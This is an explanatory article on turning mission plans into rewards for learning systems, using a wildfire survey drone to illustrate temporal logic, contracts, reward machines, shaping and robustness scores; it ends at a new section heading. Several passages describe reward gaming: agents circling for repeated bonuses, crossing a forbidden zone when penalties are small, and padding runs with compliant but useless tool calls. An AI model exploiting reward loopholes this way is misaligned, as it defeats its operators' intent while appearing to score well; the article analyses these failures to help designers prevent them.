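# Reward design for autonomous systems that must follow mission plans

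## Mission plans, contracts, intent and reward

Reward design means deciding how to reward a learning system for what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers train drones, robots, driving software and language-model agents this way. Many of these systems also have a mission plan, which sets out their tasks, the order and deadlines for those tasks, and the limits that apply while the system carries them out. The plan affects training only if someone turns it into reward or builds it into the system as a limit. The behaviour that earns the most reward can therefore depart from the plan, and the plan may include only part of what the operator wanted.

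In the running example, an operator sends out a survey drone after a wildfire to look for stranded people. The drone must photograph site A and then site B, never enter zone N, and land with at least 20% of its battery left.

### Policy, reward and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a tuple of five parts, written here as S, Act, P, r and γ. S is the set of states the world can be in, and Act is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function r gives a number at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the drone, a state might include its position, its battery charge and the photographs taken so far, and an action might be changing speed or taking a photograph. The agent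 is the learned system that acts. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and gives either one action for each state, a = π(s), or a probability for each action in that state, π(a|s).

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, therefore requires the state to include everything in the past that makes a difference to the future. A state made up of only position and battery charge fails this requirement here, because a photograph of B should earn its full reward only if A came first. The designer has to add a record of A to the state. One organised way to do this is with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a plan and issues reward on its transitions.

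Training maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over a run. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024), a thesis on small drones, uses the common discounted form:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because wind and other chance events make the return vary from flight to flight, the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. In the textbook chapter, the return for tasks with a natural end can also be the plain sum of rewards, without γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 37 to the return, and one that arrives 300 steps from now adds about 5. The drone's battery rule applies only at landing, so a penalty for breaking it has little effect on the return calculated at take-off unless the designer makes the penalty very large or sets γ closer to 1.

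The textbook chapter advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In its chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but lose the game. The advice is sound, but it fits mission plans awkwardly because much of any plan specifies how to achieve the goal. For example, the drone must reach B after A, and by a route around N.

### The mission in temporal logic

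A goal that specifies only the final state cannot express such a plan. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that follow natural-language instructions, Quartey (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a book to a sofa. Requiring the robot to reach the sofa while avoiding some region is different from requiring only that it end up there. Temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, can express the difference. It combines simple statements that are true or false at each step, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators.

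| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ○p, or X p | p holds at the following step |
| Eventually | ◇p, or F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| Always | □p, or G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| Until | p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

*Synthesis of coordination programs from linear temporal logic* (2019) takes two of the four temporal operators, next and until, as basic and defines the other two from them. "Eventually p" is defined as "true until p", and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

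For the drone, let photoA and photoB mean that it takes photograph A or B, respectively, at this step, inN that it is inside the zone, touchdown that it lands at this step, and reserve that its battery holds at least 20%. The zone rule is then □¬inN. For visits to regions in sequence, *Physics-based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) uses nested "eventually" operators, which here gives ◇(photoA ∧ ◇photoB). But a drone that photographs B, then A, then B again satisfies that formula. If the drone's operator meant that it must not photograph B before its first photograph of A, the formula has to be (¬photoB U photoA) ∧ ◇photoB.

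English "then" fits both readings. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a system for turning plain-language robot requirements into controllers, explicitly requires its translator to preserve the full meaning, add no assumption about ordering that the text does not state, and check whether each "until" is strong. A strong "until", the kind in the table, requires the awaited event to happen. Under a weak "until", a drone that took no photographs would satisfy the ordering clause.

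With the stricter reading, the whole mission becomes:

(¬photoB U photoA) ∧ ◇(photoB ∧ ◇touchdown) ∧ □¬inN ∧ □(touchdown → reserve)

In words, the plan requires a photograph of A before any photograph of B, then a photograph of B, and then a landing. The vehicle must never be inside N, and it must have at least 20% of its battery left at every landing. This is a specification, a plan precise enough for a machine to check. However, "eventually" sets no time limit, so a landing days late would still satisfy it. Plans with deadlines need a version of the logic that attaches time limits to the operators. The standard logic also describes infinite runs, so a checker for a mission that ends has to repeat the last state forever or use a variant for finite runs.

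### The mission as a contract

The formula lists what the drone must do and omits the conditions under which anyone could expect it to. A behavioural contract adds them. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, the main reference on the subject, developed the idea for cars, aircraft and other machines whose parts come from many suppliers. They trace a recurrent cause of failed projects to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will have to work, and a contract brings such hidden assumptions into the open. It has two halves. The assumptions describe the surroundings, and the guarantees describe what the system does in surroundings of that kind. For the survey drone:

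- **Assume** that the air over both sites is clear enough for the camera, that the map of zone N is correct, that the wind stays below an agreed speed, and that the battery is full at take-off.
- **Guarantee** the formula above.

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives the exact definition. A property is a subset of all possible behaviours, which here are all complete flights. A contract is a pair of properties, the assumptions Asm and the guarantees Gua. A component, such as the drone M, is the set of behaviours it can display. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie within Asm. The drone implements the contract if, in every legal environment, every resulting behaviour lies within Gua. Putting a component into an environment keeps only the behaviours that both allow, so the condition is equivalent to M ∩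 Asm ⊆ Gua. This means that if a flight in M satisfies the assumptions, it must also meet the guarantees, while a flight that breaks an assumption does not violate the contract.

In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) use the proof assistant Coq to check a theory in which a contract counts as satisfied, and guarantees nothing, when its assumption fails. If smoke over site A breaks the contract's assumption, the drone may fly straight into zone N and still count as a correct implementation.

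No sensible operator means that, so the operator should write two contracts. The first guarantees the photographs and assumes clear air. The second guarantees the zone and battery rules and assumes only the map, the wind and the full battery. Incer and colleagues define a conjunction under which both "if … then" statements hold at once, so in smoke the drone no longer has to deliver the photographs but must still follow the zone and battery rules. Deleting the clear-air assumption would not work, because in their ordering that produces a stricter contract, valid in more environments, which no drone with an ordinary camera could fulfil.

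### Smoke over site A

Suppose the drone arrives and smoke hides site A. It cannot follow the plan as written, because A comes before B and the drone cannot see A. It could wait for the smoke to clear, skip A and fly on to B, or return. Waiting uses battery that the flight to B may need, skipping breaks the order, and returning abandons both tasks. The plan does not rank these failures, and neither do the two contracts, since all three choices satisfy them as long as the drone keeps out of N and lands with its reserve. Only the intent, to find stranded people, provides a basis for choosing, and the choice still depends on facts outside the plan, such as how fast the smoke is moving, where people were last seen, and whether a ground crew could reach A on foot if it knew that the drone had seen nothing there.

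Intent is the outcome the operator wants from the mission. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes intent from a plan by its flexibility about how to reach the desired end state. In armies, a commander's orders include a short statement of what would count as success, so that subordinates can change course when the plan fails. Holder sorts what a robot might do with intent into seven types of increasing difficulty. The first is following a basic command, such as carrying an object from one point to another, where the robot chooses little beyond its path. The fifth is adapting the assignment when the situation changes, for which the robot must know the mission's end state and how its tasks are ranked. When smoke appears over A, the survey drone's task changes from the first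 type to the fifth.

People are not especially good at following intent either. Holder recounts a field experiment by Shattuck (2000) in which army battalion commanders wrote orders and their company commanders planned from them. Each company commander then received reports that the situation had changed and had to say what to do next. The battalion commanders judged 17 of 32 responses to match their intent, and 6 of the 17 were poor matches on closer inspection. How long the officers had served together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant. The sample is small, but the result should lower expectations of any measure of adherence to intent, since the standard is the judgement of the person who wrote the order. A later experiment in Holder's review, by Winner and colleagues (2007), found that statements that gave priorities produced better shared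 understanding and adaptability than statements that prescribed a course of action. For the drone, adding the line "seeing both sites matters more than the order" would settle the choice between skipping A and going home.

Another approach is to write failures and other difficult cases into the contract. Murray's *Contracts of Reactivity* uses the framework of Benveniste and colleagues to develop a theory of contracts centred on reactions to failures. Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents in companies, with contracts that list what an agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must abstain or pass the decision to a person. Song presents worked cases but no controlled experiment. The method's rule that missing evidence is not a verified negative suits the drone well. A database timeout does not show that capacity is zero, and a photograph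 of smoke does not show that site A is empty. The approach is limited because someone has to anticipate problems such as smoke when writing the contract.

*EmbodiedIntentBench* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns a drone operator's request, such as locating people after a flood, into a mission contract with goals and the evidence needed for them, deadlines, reporting duties and resource limits. A separate evaluator, which alone has access to the targets' true positions, then decides whether a simulated mission fulfilled the contract. In one set of warehouse missions, an image-recognition set-up that could detect 87.5% of the visible targets (its recall) completed 1 of 16 missions, while a set-up with lower recall completed 14. Processing takes time, and the drone misses the views that pass while its computer is busy. A designer who had rewarded recall would have picked the wrong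 set-up. The evaluator still scores against the written contract, so it doesn't measure any wish the operator left out.

Anyone claiming that a system adheres must therefore specify whether it adheres to the plan, the contracts or the intent. A drone that skips site A when it is smoky and finds two people at site B has broken the plan but kept both contracts and served the intent. A drone that photographs both sites in order on a clear day, but from too high to make out a person, has kept the plan and the contracts without serving the intent.

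### Three places for a requirement

Designers can put a written requirement, such as the rule about zone N, into the reward, a hard constraint, or a check of the run.

If the rule is a reward term, the system can break it in exchange for more reward elsewhere. Suppose that a photograph of B earns 100, each step inside N loses 5, and γ is 0.99, leaving A out of the sum. The lawful route takes 200 steps. A shortcut takes 100, two of them inside N about halfway along. Discounted to take-off, the lawful route is worth about 13 and the shortcut about 31, so the best policy crosses the zone. A penalty of 20 per step makes the lawful route better, but only until the photograph becomes more valuable or the detour longer. The textbook chapter has a milder case, a robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Its designer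 has treated a rescue as equivalent to losing three cans, which is probably fine for this task.

A hard constraint is a limit that an agent may not break for any amount of reward. A shield can impose one by replacing the agent's action when it would break a specification. This suits zone N better than a penalty does, provided that the map is right and the shield allows for the wind. Hard constraints can also conflict. If headwinds mean that the drone can land with 20% of its battery left only by flying through N, it cannot keep both rules, so someone must decide beforehand which one takes priority.

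The third option is to monitor the agent's behavior without intervening. A monitor is a program that examines a run, either during the flight or afterwards, and reports whether a specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Benveniste and colleagues note that engineers can generate monitors automatically from formal contracts, for use in testing or on board. Monitoring prevents violations only if a person or another component acts on the reports. The options are easy to combine. Song, for example, enforces prohibitions outside the language model and also classifies every finished run against the contract. The drone's formula could likewise be used to define the reward, the shield and the monitor, but then none of them would catch an omission in the formula.

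### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about how well these methods work comes from several sources, which support different conclusions. A theorem can establish that every policy with the highest return satisfies a given formula for all runs in its mathematical model, but it does not cover conditions the model omits, such as smoke. Training experiments show what a particular algorithm learned from a particular reward, mostly in simulation, where researchers can change one thing at a time. Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers show what people write and which mistakes they make, but not how an agent trained on those rewards would behave. Observations of working systems include the effects of real weather and real operators, but they rarely isolate a cause, and publicly reported cases are seldom a representative sample. Tests and monitors check only the runs they examine,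 and only against the requirements someone wrote down.

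## Theory: rewards computed from a mission plan

Photographing site B completes the survey drone's next task if it has already photographed site A, but otherwise permanently breaks the ordering rule. The drone's position and battery charge can be the same in both cases, so the reward has to depend on what the drone has already done.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, call such a reward non-Markovian. They give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door, where closing it deserves a reward only because of the earlier actions. In general, the best behaviour under such a reward may depend on the entire history, which gets longer with every step. The drone, however, only has to know how far through the plan it is.

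### The drone's reward machine

A reward machine tracks exactly that. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by five parts:

- K, a finite set of machine states
- k₀, the machine state at the start of a run
- a set of terminal states, which end the run
- δ(k, σ), which gives the next machine state
- w(k, σ), which gives the reward for this step

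Here σ is the set of propositions, such as photoA or inN, that are true at this step. A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), works out σ from the old state, the action and the new state. (In the general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function instead of a number.)

The drone's mission needs three working states and two terminal ones. In k₀ the drone has taken no photographs, in k₁ it has photographed A, and in k₂ it has photographed A and then B. The terminal states are "done" and "failed".

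| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ | photoA | k₁ | 0 |
| k₀ | photoB | failed | 0 |
| k₁ | photoB | k₂ | 0 |
| k₂ | touchdown with reserve | done | 1 |
| k₀, k₁ or k₂ | inN, or touchdown without reserve | failed | 0 |
| k₀, k₁ or k₂ | anything else | no change | 0 |

If a photograph and an entry into N happen on the same step, the step counts as a failure. Landing in k₀ or k₁ with enough battery changes nothing, because the formula in the previous section allows extra landings as long as the battery reserve remains after each one.

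If smoke prevents the drone from photographing A, the drone can never reach "done", and from then on it earns 0 under the table whether it hovers safely or flies into zone N. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) allows for a negative reward at every step after a safety violation, which at least makes flying into zone N worse than hovering.

The reward also depends on the labelling function L. Camacho and colleagues assume that the agent can always detect whether each proposition is true. If L outputs photoA when the camera has recorded only smoke, the machine moves to k₁ and the drone can earn full reward for a mission it has not carried out.

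### The product with the environment

To train on this reward, the designer combines the machine with the environment. The new state is the pair (s, k), and each step runs as follows:

1. The policy reads (s, k) and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), as before.
3. The labelling function computes σ = L(s, a, s′).
4. The machine moves to k′ = δ(k, σ) and issues the reward w(k, σ).
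5. The learning algorithm records the step from (s, k) to (s′, k′).

The drone over B is now in one of two states, (s, k₀) or (s, k₁). Taking a photograph leads to failure from the first and to progress from the second, and the policy can choose differently in each. Reward again depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Any standard algorithm can therefore be used to train on the product, and any guarantee that it finds an optimal policy still holds.

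The product has more states than the environment alone. With 10,000 combinations of position and battery charge, the drone's product has 30,000 working states. A deadline can add many more, because a machine that has to count up to 300 steps needs roughly 300 copies of each working state. It is usually simpler to put a clock in the environment's state. A machine with finitely many states cannot count without an upper limit. It can check that the drone takes ten photographs of B, but not that the drone takes equal numbers of photographs of A and B when those numbers may be arbitrarily large.

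Writing the machine down also lets the algorithm work out what any step would have earned from every other machine state, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it can only sample the reward function. For example, a drone that photographs B too early has failed, but the same movement and photograph would have succeeded from k₁, and the algorithm can learn from that imagined step as well as from the real one. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that it still converges to an optimal policy with these imagined steps, provided it keeps a table of all the estimates and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

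Their other method, which trains a separate policy for each transition, has no such guarantee. The policy for "photograph A" learns to take the photograph as fast as possible, even from a viewpoint far from B.

### From formula to machine

The drone's machine is small enough to write by hand. For larger plans, Camacho and colleagues describe a two-step translation. Software first turns the temporal-logic formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has states and transitions like those above but only accepts or rejects a run. The designer then attaches a reward to reaching an accepting state.

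One way to see where the automaton's states come from is to ask after each step what the formula still requires. At the start it requires everything:

(¬photoB U photoA) ∧ ◇(photoB ∧ ◇touchdown) ∧ □¬inN ∧ □(touchdown → reserve)

Photographing A permanently satisfies the "until" clause. The remainder, ◇(photoB ∧ ◇touchdown) and the two "always" clauses, is k₁. Photographing B then reduces the "eventually" clause to ◇touchdown, which gives k₂. If the drone photographs B first, the "until" clause is false whatever happens next, so the automaton moves to "failed". Histories that leave the same remainder can share a state, so a finite automaton can represent infinitely many possible flights.

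A single step inside N makes an "always" clause such as □¬inN false, but no number of steps outside N makes it true until the flight is over. Logicians call such a clause safe. They call a clause co-safe if some finite sequence of steps can settle it as true. The drone's plan contains both kinds, so the machine can issue its reward at the landing only because the run ends there. If the simulator let the drone take off again, the drone could collect the reward and then fly into N.

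Translation preserves whatever the designer wrote, including the wrong reading of "then". In *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. The paper uses the program Spot to compile the formula ◇(button ∧ ○◇cylinder) ∧ □¬blue and gives a reward of 1 on acceptance. The task is nearly the same as the drone's mission, but the formula takes the looser reading. With the button as A and the cylinder as B, it would accept B, then A, then B again. Adalat and Belardinelli's worked example, ¬a U (a ∧ ◇b), would also accept that sequence.

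Discounting can also add a preference for speed that is not in the formula. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume an environment without chance events, so the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. With wind, these can be different policies. Suppose one route takes 150 steps and always succeeds, and another takes 100 steps but passes so close to N that a gust blows the drone into it one time in ten. At γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.22, for the safe route and 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33, for the risky one. Training therefore favours the risky route, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

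In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, but Camacho and colleagues say that existing tools work well in practice. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, object that large compiled automata make it hard to see what the original task was. They write a small reward machine by hand and use temporal logic only to define the events on its transitions.

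Formulas can also contain conditions on data, such as the drone's altitude being below 40 metres. *Do It for HER* (2026) replaces each such condition with a propositional letter and compiles the resulting formula into a simple reward machine as usual. During the run, a solver checks the conditions at each step.

### A bonus without end

A machine that issues a single reward at the landing gives a learning algorithm very little feedback. An untrained drone flies at random and almost never completes the mission, so it almost never receives a reward. Designers therefore tend to add a reward for partial progress. The obvious choice is a bonus of 0.1 for visiting A.

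Suppose that the designer pays it on every visit and that the drone can leave A and return every 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, and the first visit 10 steps away, circling without end is worth

0.1 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.95

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 for finishing the mission in 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Collecting one bonus on the way raises the total to about 0.46. Circling A is worth more than this, so the best policy circles A and never goes to B.

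A finite battery hardly helps, because circling is still worth about 0.90 if the battery lasts 300 steps. A larger reward for finishing would help, but the size needed depends on γ. Once the drone is at A with 90 steps to go, leaving is worth more than circling only if the final reward exceeds about 2.3. If the designer raises γ to 0.999, perhaps to give more weight to the battery rule at landing, the threshold rises to about 10.9.

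The same thing happened in an early experiment on learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

A simple fix is to have the reward machine give the bonus for the transition from k₀ to k₁ instead of for the visit itself. No transition leads back to k₀, so the drone can collect the bonus only once per run. Circling A is then worth about 0.09, and finishing is worth about 0.46.

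This removes the loop but can still change which policy is best. Suppose the drone can photograph A from a near viewpoint at step 10 and finish at step 100, or from a farther one at step 40 and finish at step 96. The farther viewpoint is better without the bonus (0.38 against 0.37), but the near one is better with it (0.46 against 0.45). The difference is small here but grows with the bonus, and a designer would rarely notice it.

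### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with higher numbers for states closer to completion. The shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is then

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step towards completion earns something, and a step back costs something. To see the effect on a whole run of T steps, add up the extra terms with their discounts:

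[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second against the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. If the middle term is zero, shaping shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change.

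Klassen makes the corresponding argument for single decisions. In each state, shaping lowers the best achievable return of every action by exactly Φ(s). The best action therefore stays the best, and the gaps between actions do not change, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

The middle term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes in a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. With γ = 1, the usual theorem requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state with a potential of zero. For runs that stop, Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a nonzero final potential can make an agent choose wrongly. In his example, an agent chooses between two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and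 the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ avoids this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit.

Potentials applied to the product can depend on the machine state. Let Φ be 0 in k₀, 0.3 in k₁, 0.6 in k₂ and 0 in both terminal states, with γ = 0.99. Photographing A gives the drone a reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0, or 0.297. Each step it spends in k₁ after that gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.003. If it stays there forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.003 × 99, or 0.297, which cancels the gain. If a time limit ended the run after 100 steps and the designer forgot to reset the potential to 0, the drone would keep a net discounted reward of about 0.11 for getting as far as A.

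Good potentials estimate the return still to come. Klassen describes one of the original test problems, in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the state includes a record of the flags collected so far. With a reward of −1 per step, the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps to go directly to the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues automate the choice of potentials for simple reward machines. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any transition, and derive the potentials from the values of the machine's states.

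Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why this can speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. The potentials therefore act as a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience. The speed-up isn't guaranteed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains on a simulated humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms were less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms.

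Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. When the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics, the only changes certain to preserve the optimal policies are adding a difference of potentials and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that it is.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for endless runs, shaping preserves the order of all possible distributions of trajectories if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states. An engineer who compares the shaped return of a drone launched from base with that of a drone launched near B may therefore rank them wrongly. Shaping also preserves the original reward's faults along with its optimum, such as a failure to specify the altitude at which a photograph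 is useful.

### Scoring how well a flight satisfies the plan

The propositions in the drone's machine are either true or false. A drone that clears the edge of N by one metre gets the same label as one that clears it by a hundred. Signal temporal logic, which has the time limits that deadlines need, works with measured quantities instead. It also comes with a robustness score, ρ, which says by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition:

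| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not p | −ρ(p) |
| p and q | the smaller of ρ(p) and ρ(q) |
| p or q | the larger of ρ(p) and ρ(q) |
| always p, from time a to time b | the smallest ρ(p) in that interval |
| eventually p, from time a to time b | the largest ρ(p) in that interval |

A trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score violates it. A trajectory with a score of zero may do either.

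Suppose that the drone must stay at or above 30 metres for five readings and must come down to 40 metres or lower at least once, to get a usable photograph. Two flights record these altitudes in metres:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 50 | 45 | 32 | 44 | 50 |
| Flight 2 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 32 | 33 |

For the "always" rule, flight 1 has margins of 20, 15, 2, 14 and 20, and flight 2 has margins of 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3. The smallest margin in each flight is 2. For the "eventually" rule, each flight's best margin is 40 − 32 = 8. Joining the rules with "and" takes the smaller of 2 and 8, so both flights score 2.

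Yet flight 2 is more dangerous. A downdraught that lowered the drone by 4 metres during a single reading would break the rule in flight 1 only at the third reading, but in flight 2 at any reading. The minimum does not reflect flight 2's repeated near-misses. Mehdipour and colleagues distinguish masking, in which only one part of the formula determines the score, from locality, in which only one moment does. Both effects make training harder, because raising flight 2's first reading to 50 metres would make the flight safer without changing its score.

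The minimum also compares quantities in different units. Suppose the battery rule is added and the drone lands with 25% left, 5 percentage points above its reserve. With altitude in metres, the score is the smaller of 2 and 5, and the drone can raise it only by flying higher. With altitude in feet, the 2-metre margin becomes 6.6, the score is 5, and the drone can raise it only by saving battery. The verdict is the same because changing the units never changes a margin's sign, but training would reward different behaviour. Mehdipour and colleagues make the comparison explicit by rescaling all signals to a common range, though someone still has to decide how many metres of clearance are worth one per cent of battery.

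They replace the minimum with averages. For an "always" rule that the trajectory satisfies, they use a geometric mean, which gives a higher score when the margins are consistently good. With the altitude margins divided by 100 metres and a version for separate readings, flight 1 scores about 0.14 and flight 2 about 0.03. The sign keeps its meaning, so a positive score still means that the trajectory satisfies the rule. Their full version also covers continuous time, which matters for zone N because a drone can be outside the zone at two successive readings and cut across its corner in between.

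Other variants also have drawbacks. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares several. A common variant smooths the minimum and maximum so that small improvements always affect the score, but the sign of the score then no longer reliably shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) presents a smooth measure for which a positive score guarantees satisfaction, although a trajectory that narrowly satisfies the formula may still get a negative score.

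*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) adds up the score for "eventually" over every moment when the condition holds, to favour trajectories that satisfy it for longer. That suits a robot that should settle at its goal, but the survey drone would learn to linger below 40 metres even though the plan requires only a single descent.

It is also unclear when to give such a score as a reward. The score for a whole flight is final only at the end, so giving it then makes rewards rare again. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that, for formulas spanning a long period, the value partway through is a poor predictor of the outcome and makes it hard to keep the reward a function of the current state. They prefer to use short formulas, evaluated over a sliding window, as events in a reward machine.

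Adalat and Belardinelli instead store the smallest and largest values so far in registers and, at every step, give a reward equal to the current degree of satisfaction, a score between 0 and 1. Because the reward depends on the registers, the policy needs them as input. Rewarding the score at every step can recreate the endless bonus. If the run ends on completion, a drone that holds its score at 0.8 and never finishes receives a discounted total of about 80 at γ = 0.99, while one that finishes at once receives 1. Using the current score as a potential avoids this because the drone is then rewarded only for changes in the score.

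### Penalising distance from the planned route

Many plans include a route, and the most direct way to reward a drone for following it is to subtract a penalty at each step in proportion to the drone's distance from the route. This method needs no temporal logic or reward machine, and it works as long as the planned route remains the right one to follow.

Suppose a rescue helicopter occupies part of the route. The drone can get round it by flying 50 metres to one side from step 20 to step 79 and still finish at step 100. With a penalty of 0.001 per metre, each of those 60 steps incurs a penalty of 0.05. Discounted at 0.99, the penalties sum to about 1.85 and the finish adds 0.37, for a total of about −1.5. Hovering on the line until the battery runs out gives a total of 0. The best policy is therefore to hover in front of the helicopter, or to fly at it if the reward has no term for collisions.

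The detour becomes worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.0002 per metre, which also cuts the penalty for pointless wandering to a fifth. An operator would approve of the detour but object to the wandering, and no single weight can separate them because the penalty depends only on the distance travelled, not the reason for it.

Distance from the route can serve as a potential instead. A drone that leaves the line then loses reward on the way out and regains it on the way back, apart from small adjustments for discounting that cancel over the whole run. This may help a new drone learn roughly where to fly. But by the same theorem, this potential cannot make the best policy follow the line. If the route itself matters, perhaps because the operator has clearance only for that corridor, the designer has to add the corridor to the plan as a separate rule and specify what should happen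 when something blocks it.

### Paying for the share of clauses satisfied

A contract with many clauses suggests another direct encoding, which is to check every clause at every step and pay the fraction that the agent satisfies. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDisaster*, train language-model agents this way. Their agents analyse satellite images and maps after floods, fires and other disasters. A central orchestrator assigns each subtask to a specialist agent with a contract in six parts: the subgoal, its context, the type of output, the evidence required, the output format, and the conditions for completion and failure. Fixed checks then decide whether each step complies. If m of the n checks fail, the contract reward for that step is

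1 − m/n

The training reward is a reward for completing the whole task plus the sum of these amounts over all the steps at which the agent was active, multiplied by a weight. A penalty for long or repetitive runs is then subtracted.

Hasan and colleagues check each step to assign credit more accurately within a team of agents. If the team receives only one reward at the end, an agent that made a mistake gets full credit when another agent repairs it. In their tests, the reinforcement-learning stage raised answer accuracy from 82% to 90%, though contract satisfaction rose by less than one percentage point.

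Weighting every clause equally can penalize a serious violation less than a minor one. Suppose the survey drone's contract has ten clauses, one forbidding zone N and nine covering routine matters such as timestamps, log format and position reports. A 100-step flight that spends two steps inside N loses 0.1 for each and scores 99.8 out of 100. A flight that stays out of N but leaves the timestamps off its log scores 90. Adding more routine clauses further reduces the penalty for entering N, so a more thorough contract can give weaker protection against the most serious violation.

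Checking single steps also favours clauses that a drone can easily satisfy by doing nothing. "If the drone lands, it has its reserve" is true at every step in the air. "If the air is clear, photograph the site" is true in smoke, so a drone could earn credit by staying there. "Eventually photograph A" cannot be judged false before the end. A drone that hovers outside N and keeps its log in order would satisfy nearly everything such checks can measure.

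Longer runs also earn more contract reward. Hasan and colleagues added their efficiency penalty partly because an agent could otherwise comply with its contract while making valid but uninformative tool calls. Each extra fully compliant step adds the contract weight to the total, so the agent still gains by padding the run if that weight exceeds the penalty for one more step. The designer could weight the clauses unequally so that crossing zone N loses more reward, but enough correct timestamps would still make up for the loss.

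## Theory: hard constraints, priorities and contracts between agents

A penalty for crossing zone N will keep the survey drone out if it exceeds the most the drone can gain by crossing, even if other rewards could in principle offset the penalty. That maximum gain is easy to calculate for a single route but much harder once wind, other rules or other drones are involved.

### How large a penalty has to be

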